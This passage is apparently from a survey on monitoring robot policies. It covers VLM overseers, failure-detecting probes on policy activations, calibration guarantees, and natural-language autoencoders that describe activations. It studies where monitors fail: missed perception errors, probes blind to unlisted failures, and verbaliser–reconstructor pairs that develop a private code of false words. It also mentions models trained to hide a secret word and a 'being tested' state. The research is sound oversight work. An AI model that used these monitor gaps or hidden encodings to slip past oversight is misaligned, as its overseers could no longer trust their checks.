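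Wu and colleagues also had each system judge whether individual plans were acceptable. Under the changed instructions, FOREWARN judged 75% of the plans correctly and the classifier 23%. When the researchers checked FOREWARN's parts separately, the world model's predictions were correct 78% of the time, the descriptions 80% and the final reasoning 88%. Most of the errors therefore arose before the language model made a judgment, and the researchers identify the world model as the main weakness.

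In one example, the VLM chose a plan for serving the guest because it would avoid spilling or contaminating the drink. The instruction mentioned neither danger, so the system applied a rule that nobody had written. But the researchers had helped it by writing the training descriptions by hand and including which part of the cup the gripper touched, because they knew this would matter.

### Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations

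Some hazards come from the way ordinary things are combined. A Tesla once detected a stream of traffic lights on an open road because the truck ahead was carrying them, switched off. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call these semantic anomalies in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. Each object is familiar and the car may identify it correctly, but its surroundings change what it means. An anomaly detector can miss such a scene because nothing in it looks new. A formal monitor could check the rule "stop at every red light", but the rule is wrong here.

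Elhafsi and colleagues recreated these cases in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector listed the objects in the car's camera images, such as "traffic light on a truck". A language model, text-davinci-003 from 2022, was then prompted to assess, for each object in turn, whether it was common on the road, whether it could influence the car, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The researchers compared this monitor with two others, both applied to an object-detection network. One used the Mahalanobis distance of the network's activations, and the other, SCOD, estimated the uncertainty of its outputs.

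| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards | Traffic lights on trucks | Strange objects, such as an elephant | Normal moments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |

The scoring favours monitors that raise many alarms. An anomaly counted as detected if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view, but false alarms were counted moment by moment. A monitor that flagged 22% of moments at random would catch 92% of the anomalies that stayed in view for ten checks, or five seconds. This can't explain the whole result, because the Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly as many normal moments and caught only 48% of the anomalies overall. The language model's lead on billboards and trucks is therefore probably real, but the monitor was far from ready for use, since it flagged 46%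 of the moments in ordinary drives past working traffic lights.

Many of its errors came from the object detector, which sometimes reported a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers gave the language model correct descriptions, it caught all 50 anomalies and flagged only 8% of normal moments. As with FOREWARN, the language model's judgment was better than the descriptions it was given. A newer language model would probably judge better, but it couldn't correct a false description unless it had another source of information.

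The same dependence makes the monitor useless against errors in perception. If the object detector misses a pedestrian, the language model receives a description of an empty road, with no sign of the error. In normal drives, the monitor raised an alarm for only 9% of the detector's mistakes but flagged 42% of the moments without a mistake. SCOD caught 80% of the mistakes, with a similar false-alarm rate of 46%.

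### Unusual for a person, harmless for the policy

A second experiment by Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether such alarms predict what a learned policy will do. A simulated arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. In 250 runs the object resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head when the blocks were purple, and in another 250 it did not. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the other objects, which agrees quite well with human judgment. An autoencoder, used as an anomaly detector that flags images it can't reconstruct well, flagged 51% of the lookalikes and 24% of the others.

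But the language model's alarms did not predict failure. With lookalikes on the table, it flagged 113 of the 136 runs that failed (83%) and 103 of the 114 that succeeded (90%). Part of the reason is that the model was prompted to flag any resemblance "just in case". The policy also failed in about 30% of runs with no extra object, often by reaching for empty parts of the table.

Training on human writing gives a language model a lot of information about what might confuse a person, but not necessarily about what confuses a given policy. A list of the objects on the table doesn't supply that information either. This is one of the better arguments for reading the policy's activations, which might show whether it is treating the spatula as a block. An overseer with that information could ignore the spatulas that the policy has recognised. The monitor in this experiment had no access to the activations,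 so the experiment did not test this idea.

### Calm failures and erratic ones

A robot can also fail without any strange object or new instruction. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides such failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, and the arm may jerk or hit something. In the other kind, the policy consistently follows a plan that doesn't work, for instance by putting an object down in the wrong place. The paper's system, Sentinel, detects erratic failures with a score based on the consistency of the robot's actions, and detects the other kind with a VLM that monitors video.

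Like the consistency score of Seligmann and colleagues, this one compares successive plans where they overlap. Comparing two single plans can be misleading, because a policy may have two equally good ways around an obstacle and choose between them at random. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and compares the two sets. If half of the plans go left and half go right both times, the sets match and the distance is close to zero. If nearly all go left the first time and nearly all go right the next, the distance is large. The score adds up these distances over the run:

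$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk.$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps between plans, $\bar\pi_{ik}$ and $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ are the distributions of the overlapping actions under the old and new plans, and $D$ measures the distance between them. An alarm sounds when the total passes a conformal threshold. Because the score is cumulative, it can reveal a slight jitter that lasts for the whole run as well as a single abrupt change.

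The researchers tested several detectors on the box-closing task with altered box sizes, where most failures were erratic.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the policy's image encoding from past successes | 100% | 100% |
| Consistency of actions | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-4o watching video | 69% | 5% |
| Sentinel (alarm from either of the last two) | 100% | 10% |

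Two detectors that used general-purpose image encoders also flagged every successful run. All three detectors had responded to the new box size, even though the policy could often handle it. GPT-4o avoided this mistake, but the consistency score, which uses no language, also avoided it and missed far fewer failures. Across all box sizes, including familiar ones, GPT-4o caught 77% of erratic failures. On another task, pushing a T-shaped block, measuring distance from familiar states worked well because unusual states tended to mean failure.

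Across two tasks, the consistency score alone caught 44% of calm failures. Adding the VLM raised this to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by about 7 percentage points. Agia reports the results for each task separately in the 2026 dissertation.

| Task | Failures caught by consistency alone | Failures caught by Sentinel | Change in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering an object with a cloth | 12% | 88% | From 7% to 11% |
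| Closing a box | 65% | 96% | From 3% to 14% |

The gain depended heavily on which VLM the researchers used. GPT-4o worked well on the box task but flagged 95% of successful runs on the cloth task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on the cloth task but flagged 65% of successful runs when the box sizes caused erratic failures. Sentinel used GPT-4o for the box and, for the cloth, a majority vote over Claude's answers to three different prompts. If the researchers made these choices after seeing the same test runs, the 93% is somewhat inflated. The dissertation repeats the 2024 experiments with the same VLMs, so it doesn't show whether newer ones are more consistent.

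The prompt also helped the VLM considerably. For a task in which a real robot pushes a chair under a table, the engineers wrote in the prompt that the chair should move in a fairly straight line without turning, and that the seat should end up under the table. This amounts to an informal specification. The engineers didn't have to define "fairly straight" in degrees or build a detector for "under the table", which saved a lot of work compared with a formal monitor, but they still had to say what mattered. Sentinel therefore shows that a VLM can check an informal rule, but not that it can supply a rule nobody gave it, as the cup of water example requires.

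### Whether there is time to judge

FOREWARN can take 3.7 seconds because it decides before the arm moves. Prediction takes 0.1 seconds of this, the six descriptions take 1.3, and choosing among them takes most of the rest. Sentinel consults its VLM only twice per run, on the grounds that a robot that is stalled or drifting off course rarely needs to be stopped at once. Erratic failures do need a fast response, but the VLM was also more likely to miss them because the jerks are hard to see in video.

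A faster language model would solve only part of the problem. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which uses the same steps of predicting, describing and choosing, points out that the outcomes of different plans often look identical over very short periods. Fifty milliseconds before the gripper reaches the cup, a description of only the next command would be much the same for a good grasp and a bad one. The overseer has to look further ahead, where predictions are less certain.

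FOREWARN ignores this uncertainty and describes only the most likely future for each plan. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that overseers which rely on a single prediction can fail when the effects of an action are uncertain. Suppose one way of lifting the cup spills the water one time in five. The most likely future contains no spill, so the description would not include one, and even a language model with perfect judgment would approve the plan. A probabilistic shield with an accurate model would account for the 20% risk, provided that someone had specified spilling as a failure.

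## How much of that can a small probe do without language?

A small trained probe may be able to find the useful information in the policy's activations without a language model. In MIND, a statistical model raised the alarm and the language model only explained it, and a small classifier matched FOREWARN as long as the instructions stayed the same. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test probes on robot policies more directly. The probes detect failing runs about as well as the VLMs they are compared with, or better, and are thousands of times faster. But each probe can detect only what it was trained to detect.

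### Is the robot on schedule?

The probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues built learns only from successful runs and needs no human labels. A moment $t$ in a successful run of length $T$ gets the label $1 - t/T$, the share of the run still to come. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict this label from the activations of one layer. During use, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the share that would normally remain:

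$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose a handover normally takes 10 seconds. After 8 seconds, 0.2 of it should remain. If the probe estimates 0.6, the score is 0.4, which means the robot is well behind schedule. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score and never triggers an alarm.

The main alternative probe is *SAFE* (2025), which trains a small network on activations from both successful and failed runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the two on 600 simulated runs of the policy $\pi_{0.5}$, half of which failed. They also tested an anomaly detector and Robometer, the VLM that estimates progress from video. The table shows AUROC. For unseen tasks, they trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on three others.

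| Monitor | Trained on failed runs? | Whole runs | Single moments | Whole runs, unseen tasks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.12 ms |
| Anomaly detector on the same activations | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 | 0.17 ms |
| Robometer, as released | Yes, from other robots and tasks | 0.779 | 0.666 | Not tested | 550 ms |
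| Robometer, fine-tuned on these tasks | Yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | Not tested | 550 ms |

In simulation, the probe scores 0.788 at telling moments after a failure from all others. This is clearly below SAFE and the fine-tuned Robometer, although the paper's introduction cites the score and describes the probe as matching or exceeding SAFE and Robometer. For whole runs, the probe scores 0.909, close to both. Its main strength is on unseen tasks, where it loses almost no accuracy, while the anomaly detector loses most of its accuracy.

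Part of the 0.909 may come from elapsed time. The formula adds $t/\mu$ to the score, so the score rises over time even if the probe's estimate never changes. If successful runs stop early and failed runs continue to the time limit, elapsed time alone could distinguish them. *SAFE* describes this problem in the LIBERO simulator and avoids it by cutting all runs of a task to the same length before scoring them. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention no such correction and didn't test how well elapsed time alone predicts failure. The probe also often detects failures late. With false alarms limited to 5% of successful runs, it had caught 19% of failures halfway through the run and 64% by the end.

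On a real robot arm doing familiar tasks, the paper reports that the probe averages 0.78 for single moments, compared with 0.75 for the fine-tuned Robometer and 0.69 for the anomaly detector. But the plain mean of the six published task scores is 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for the anomaly detector, so the ranking depends on the averaging method. On unseen tasks, the probe leads by 0.81 to 0.69.

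The probe's worst score was 0.26, far below guessing, on pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans barely change the image, and so barely change the activations. A robot can also spill beans without falling behind schedule. Each task had only 20 test runs, and the score for this task was 0.84 when the probe had trained on other tasks, so neither figure is reliable. Still, a robot that hands over a cup with a finger in the water is also on schedule, so a progress probe is unlikely to flag the mistake.

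### Is Robometer a fair stand-in for a language model?

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress and success from video and an instruction in words. It adds special tokens to the input of Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, and small networks compute the estimates from the VLM's internal state at those tokens. Robometer is therefore also a probe, but on a model that watches the robot instead of on the robot's policy. The comparison above shows that a probe on the policy is much faster than a probe on an outside observer, and about as accurate once the observer has been fine-tuned. Because Robometer doesn't write an answer, the comparison doesn't test judgment in language.

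Unlike the progress probe, Robometer can monitor a robot it has never seen, on a task that someone describes in a sentence. It learned to do this from over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robots. Some training examples pair a video with the wrong instruction and set the correct progress to zero, so the model has to take the instruction into account.

Two experiments compare trained readouts with language models that answer in words. On seven real tasks, Liang and colleagues measured an average F1 score of 0.81 for Robometer and 0.33 for GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025 that had no training for the purpose. GPT-5-mini scored 0.89 on moving a computer mouse and 0 on pulling out a tissue. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own probe with Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered questions about the video so far. The probe had a balanced accuracy of 84% and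 took 1 ms per step, compared with 71% and 2.3 seconds for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Both comparisons favour the trained readout. Park and colleagues also counted a run as failed if the VLM classified even one frame as a failure, so its occasional errors added up over the run. A stronger VLM, or one asked for a single verdict per run, would probably do better, but it would still have to be far faster to keep up with a probe.

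These probes also depend on language more than their size suggests. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear probe to several models and measured how well each probe separated failed runs from successful ones.

| Model that supplied the activations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, the policy itself | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma, the VLM on which $\pi_{0.5}$ is built | 0.88 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.81 |
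| Robometer, as released | 0.61 |

PaliGemma had never been trained on robot actions, yet its activations were nearly as useful as the policy's. (The paper doesn't explain why the policy's score is 0.93 here and 0.909 elsewhere.) Most of the signal therefore seems to come from a general ability to interpret images and text, to which training on actions adds a little. A probe can be small because a large model has already done most of this interpretation. When Liang and colleagues replaced Robometer's VLM with a smaller network that lacked this general training, the correlation between Robometer's ranking of runs and the true ranking fell from 0.64 to 0.01.

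### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* started from a plot of one policy's activations. Failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that a detector could learn what failure looks like in general. In SAFE-MLP, a small network gives each moment a score between 0 and 1, and the running total is the failure score. SAFE-LSTM instead uses a network with a memory of earlier moments.

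The researchers compared these with detectors that measure distances between activations. The table shows AUROC. The simulation figures are averages over four combinations of policy and simulator.

| Detector | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Best distance-based detector in simulation | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
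| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

On familiar simulated tasks, training a network worked hardly better than measuring distances. Training helped on unseen tasks, but even SAFE-MLP was not much better than guessing on the real robot's unseen tasks. In the plot for the real robot, failures did not share a common region, perhaps because the robot failed in more varied ways across the 13 real tasks. When the researchers calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and used it on new ones, false alarms stayed close to the chosen limit in two of five test settings and exceeded it in the other three.

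In one simulated setting, SAFE raised the alarm for 40% of failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. The probe had probably learned to recognize starting situations that tend to end badly, which is useful but different from detecting a mistake.

SAFE's training labels mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the run started well. The probe of Park and colleagues avoids this without anyone marking when the failure began. It is trained so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. Training also favours a clear step in the score within each failed run. In two sets of real tasks, its balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was 91% and 97%, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE-MLP.

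A probe can also be narrow. Mahato and Ren trained one on partly covered camera images, and its AUROC was 0.972 on such images but only 0.689 when the camera image shook instead. They also point out that a high score shows that the activations contain information about coming failure, but doesn't show that this information is related to the cause. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla found that an indirect signal best predicted failure in $\pi_{0.5}$. This signal was the confidence of a probe trained to identify the direction of the arm's next movement, and it predicted failure better than a similar probe for the state of the gripper.

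### Warning before the failure

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a probe called VLA-TuG to warn of a robot's failure before it happens. In each failed run, they marked the moment when the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. For training, they labelled every moment up to that point as a sign of failure and left out everything afterwards, because the probe might otherwise learn what a fallen cup looks like instead of what happens before a cup falls. On the LIBERO-X simulation, other ways of labelling the moments lowered the detection score by 24% to 50% on average.

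That score is the percentage of failures flagged before or as they happen, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector gets 100, and random alarms get at most about 20. In the hardest test, the researchers left a whole skill out of training, such as pushing buttons or stacking objects.

| Detector | New runs of familiar tasks | Unseen skills |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 |
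| SAFE-LSTM | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 56.8 | 23.5 |
| Euclidean distance to the nearest recorded moments | 68.5 | 19.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 15.9 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best detector on familiar tasks but no better than chance on unseen skills. Unlike the usual anomaly detectors, the distance-based detectors here also used failure labels. Their score is the distance from successful runs minus the distance from failed runs. In a new skill, the activations are probably far from both, so the difference means little. A detector that learns only from successful runs may instead flag a run just because the skill is new. The anomaly detector in the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues learned this way, and it also did badly on unseen tasks.

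Distances remain a reasonable choice for a robot that repeats the tasks it was trained on. Seligmann and colleagues consider detectors trained on failures unsuitable for quickly catching kinds of failure that nobody has recorded. VLA-TuG's 39.0 on unseen skills is also modest, and on unseen tasks that involved familiar skills it scored 40.2, behind SAFE-MLP's 42.3. On a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 on unseen tasks and SAFE-LSTM 25.1, but the order reverses if the marked failure times move one second later.

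VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, from a list of ten that includes a failed grasp, the wrong object, the wrong destination and no progress. The whole computation takes 0.12 ms per step, which would hardly slow even a policy that needs a new command every 50 ms. Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarest kinds before measuring accuracy, which left seven in simulation. On unseen skills, the probe's top prediction was right 20% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and its top three included the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 43%. On familiar tasks, the probe's figures were 34% and 69%. In a few demonstrations, the researchers used the prediction to choose a correction, such as moving the gripper towards the right destination, but they did not measure how often such corrections work.

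### Limiting false alarms and missed failures together

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about failures. Because Podolinsky and colleagues have recordings of failures with known times, they can calibrate for both. They look for a threshold $h$ such that

$$P\big(\text{false-alarm rate}(h) \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \text{early detection rate}(h) \ge \beta\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

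where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the targets and $\delta$ is 0.1. The method, called Learn-then-Test, goes through a list of candidate thresholds. For each one, it calculates how likely the calibration results would be if the threshold actually missed one of the targets. It accepts the threshold only if such results would be very unlikely.

This requires a wide safety margin. With 80 successful calibration runs and a false-alarm limit of 20%, a threshold can raise at most 6 false alarms at the strictness the researchers used, even though 20% of 80 is 16. It must also catch clearly more failures than the target requires. If no threshold passes both tests, the method returns none. In that case, the probe may be too weak for the targets, or there may be too few recordings to prove that it meets them.

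Podolinsky and colleagues trained and calibrated the probe 14 times on LIBERO-X, with different tasks or data each time. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, none of these attempts produced a threshold. For higher limits, the table shows results at the highest early-detection target that the method certified in at least half of the attempts. The last two columns give the share of certified attempts in which each target held on unseen tasks.

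| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Attempts with a threshold | False-alarm limit held | Detection target held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

On familiar tasks, both targets were met every time. The guarantee doesn't cover unseen tasks, but false alarms there stayed within the limit much more often than with two conformal methods set to the same limits. At limits of 15% or higher, those two methods stayed within the limit in at most 29% of attempts.

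Most of this advantage seems to come from the safety margin. An ordinary conformal threshold with a 10% limit led to false alarms in 15.6% of successful runs on unseen tasks and caught 35.3% of failures in time. The joint method with a 20% limit had almost the same rates, 15.5% and 37.0%. The joint method mainly adds a guarantee about missed failures and a clear signal when the probe can't meet the targets. The guarantee is weak, though, because a target of catching 35% of failures allows the probe to miss nearly two thirds of them.

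With both targets in hand, engineers can also work out how far to trust an alarm. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, the probability that an alarm is genuine is at least

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

More than half of the calibration runs were failures, so targets of 20% and 35% give a lower bound of about 71%. For a robot that fails in one run in ten, the same targets would give a lower bound of only 16%.

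### A new question needs a new probe

All of these probes predict what their designers chose in advance, such as whether the run is on schedule or which of ten failures is coming. VLA-TuG's list does not include a finger in a guest's water. The gripper holds the cup securely and takes it to the right place, so the probe would probably classify the run as a success. Even if the activations encode the finger clearly, nothing in the training connects it with failure. FOREWARN's classifier had the same limitation when someone told the robot the handle was oily.

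Engineers could train a probe to answer the missing question, and this now takes little time or money. VLA-TuG trains in 7 seconds on one graphics card, and calibration takes about a millisecond. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a VLM, produced the labels from video of each run, noting what went wrong and when. The labelling cost about one cent per failed run and less than $50 in total. An engineer could use a language model in the same way to find every recorded handover in which a finger touched the water, then train a probe on the results. The language model would judge the recordings beforehand, when it has plenty of time, and the probe would apply those judgments at every step.

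This only works if the recordings include fingers in the water, and it doesn't help when the standard changes from one handover to the next. The language model's mistakes also carry over to the probe. Podolinsky and colleagues used failure times and types from Gemini both to train VLA-TuG and to test it, so a consistent error by Gemini would not lower the probe's score.

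## How can anyone tell whether the translation is true?

Engineers can measure how often a probe is wrong because it answers only one question. A translation of a policy's activations is harder to check because it can contain any claim, including claims nobody has labels for. If the translator produces "gripper closes on the rim, one finger inside the cup", those words may reflect what the policy's internal state encodes about the grasp. But they may also come from the translator's general knowledge or from a reconstruction of the input, as an Activation Oracle's answers can.

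The phrase could be true in all three cases. Its source matters most when the policy is wrong about its surroundings. If the policy has mistaken the rim for the handle, a translator that relies on general knowledge or the camera image may describe the grasp correctly and so hide the policy's mistake.

### Five tests

Each of the tests in the table rules out some explanations for a convincing translation and leaves others open.

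| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the translation with known facts | Whether its claims are true | Whether they came from the policy's state |
| Put the same question to a reader without the activations | Whether the activations add anything | Whether a better reader would have needed them |
| Swap in activations from another moment | Whether the translation depends on the activations | Whether its details are right |
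| Change the state and see whether the translation changes | Whether the translation follows a particular part of the state | What that part means to the policy |
| Rebuild the state from the translation | Whether the translation contains enough to identify the state | Whether each sentence is true |

Harini and colleagues ran a partial swap test when they gave LLAMIA some tokens from the wrong chess positions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter version that keeps the list of candidate phrases fixed and swaps only the activations, so any change in the ranking of the phrases must come from the activations.

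The comparison with a reader that lacks the activations depends on how good that reader is. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Much of the information was therefore in the text, and Qwen had failed to report it.

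### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made rebuilding the state the goal of training. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises

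$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is a description written by the verbaliser $V$, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small error.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

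$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 1 and the descriptions give an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require readable English. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation, which already gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to that style. The descriptions sound like sensible summaries partly because the verbaliser was first trained to imitate summaries.

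### Why a good score allows false sentences

The loss compares a whole description with one activation, so a false sentence doesn't increase the loss if the reconstructor ignores it, and may even reduce the loss if the reconstructor has learned to interpret it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction therefore tests whether a description identifies a state, not whether it describes the state correctly. A licence plate, for example, identifies a car without describing it.

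*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) shows how large the gap between reconstruction and truth can be. Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of one trained on honest summaries. A judge model rated only 0.7% of the claims from the first autoencoder as plausible, and only 7.6% of those from the second. Both were small autoencoders for an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. The false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words may be enough for much of the reconstruction.

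*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an original description led to a better reconstruction than a version with one false claim. One altered version, for instance, changed the user's question about trademarks to a question about copyright. The original gave the better reconstruction in only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, where guessing gives 50%. It did better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Rewording a description without changing its meaning disturbed the reconstruction far more than making one claim false.

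The test covered only 35 conversations and assumed that the original descriptions were true. Some of the original claims were probably false, which would push the result towards 50%. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar weakness without that assumption. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter.

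Dingeto also found that the two parts can develop a private code. In all five standard training runs on artificial data where every fact was known, the verbaliser used false words that the reconstructor had learned to decode. A separately trained reconstructor exposed the code, because the coded words affected its result in only 8% to 23% of cases, down from 53% to 89% with the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

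### Which claims deserve more trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied the false claims directly. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against that text. The table's examples come from a passage about Korean history, and its percentages are Zhang and Turner's figures for this autoencoder.

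| Kind of claim | Example | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a certain quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. One description, for example, named a Korean historical source that the passage didn't mention.

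Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring positions. This is a useful guide but not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbaliser describes them all. Reconstruction was less helpful, because although deleting a true claim tended to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

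More training doesn't solve the problem. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude autoencoders, and in Zhang and Turner's honest version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate with a short final training stage that rewarded claims a judge model could verify and penalised false ones. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

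All these checks use claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. An overseer would mainly want claims about what the model believes or is about to do, and those claims could have a higher or lower error rate.

### Does the description add anything to the input?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalisers provide information that the input doesn't. The paper defines privileged information as information available from a model's internal state but not from its input or its answers. Most of the tests use a LatentQA decoder.

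They began with factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the decoder averaged 0.64 across six kinds of question. The same language model also averaged 0.64 when given only the input text. They then trained another model to recover the input text from the activations, and answers based on the recovered text again averaged 0.64. Earlier successes on these questions therefore don't show that a decoder extracts any information beyond what is in the input.

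A harder test used biographies of invented people. The researchers trained the target model on the biographies, then asked the decoder about each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a person with an Italian name might like pizza. A second version shuffled the attributes, and a third used invented names and attributes. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

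| Biographies | Language model with only the text | Decoder with the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15% | 33% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1% | 4% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when general knowledge helped. Its lead in the first row may come from being trained to give short answers, since the scoring ignored anything after the first 20 tokens. Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the decoder but not to the target model. A faithful decoder should then get nothing right, but this one got 12% to 45% right, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses from a short list of answers may explain the lower scores, but even those answers came from the decoder's knowledge.

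Karvonen and colleagues replied by testing their Activation Oracles, which have broader training, on their own set of shuffled biographies. They gave the target model only a person's name. Across three openly available target models, the oracles answered about 14% of open questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. With Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target, they answered 35% correctly. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so the activations must have supplied some of the answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how their activations differed from those of the original models revealed the word in most cases.

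I think the reply refutes the strong claim that such methods only repeat the input. It doesn't make any individual answer trustworthy, since most of the oracles' answers about the biographies were still wrong.

### Did the state affect the decision?

A description can be true of a model's state and still give the wrong reason for its behaviour. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn each edit into a change in the model's state. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse instead. They added the difference between the reconstructions of the original and edited descriptions to Claude's activation, and the rhyme changed as intended in about half of the attempts.

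They also pushed activations towards or away from a state associated with being tested. On all six evaluations, the descriptions mentioned testing more often after a push towards that state and less often after a push away from it. Šekrst and Geld accept that this state affects the descriptions, but point out that it might represent an artificial-looking prompt rather than a belief about being tested, and that the results would look the same either way.

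Explaining why a model gave an answer seems harder than describing the situation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood pressured two language models to choose certain answers to survey questions. A simple classifier using the words of the descriptions could identify the model's answer almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99) and the direction of the pressure fairly well (0.81), but it could hardly detect whether the pressure had changed the answer (at most 0.60). A linear probe on the same activations did better, so the descriptions left out information that the activations contained. Adding a true sentence about the influence helped reconstruction no more than adding its negation, which suggests that training did not reward the verbaliser for mentioning it.

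### What must be tested again on a robot

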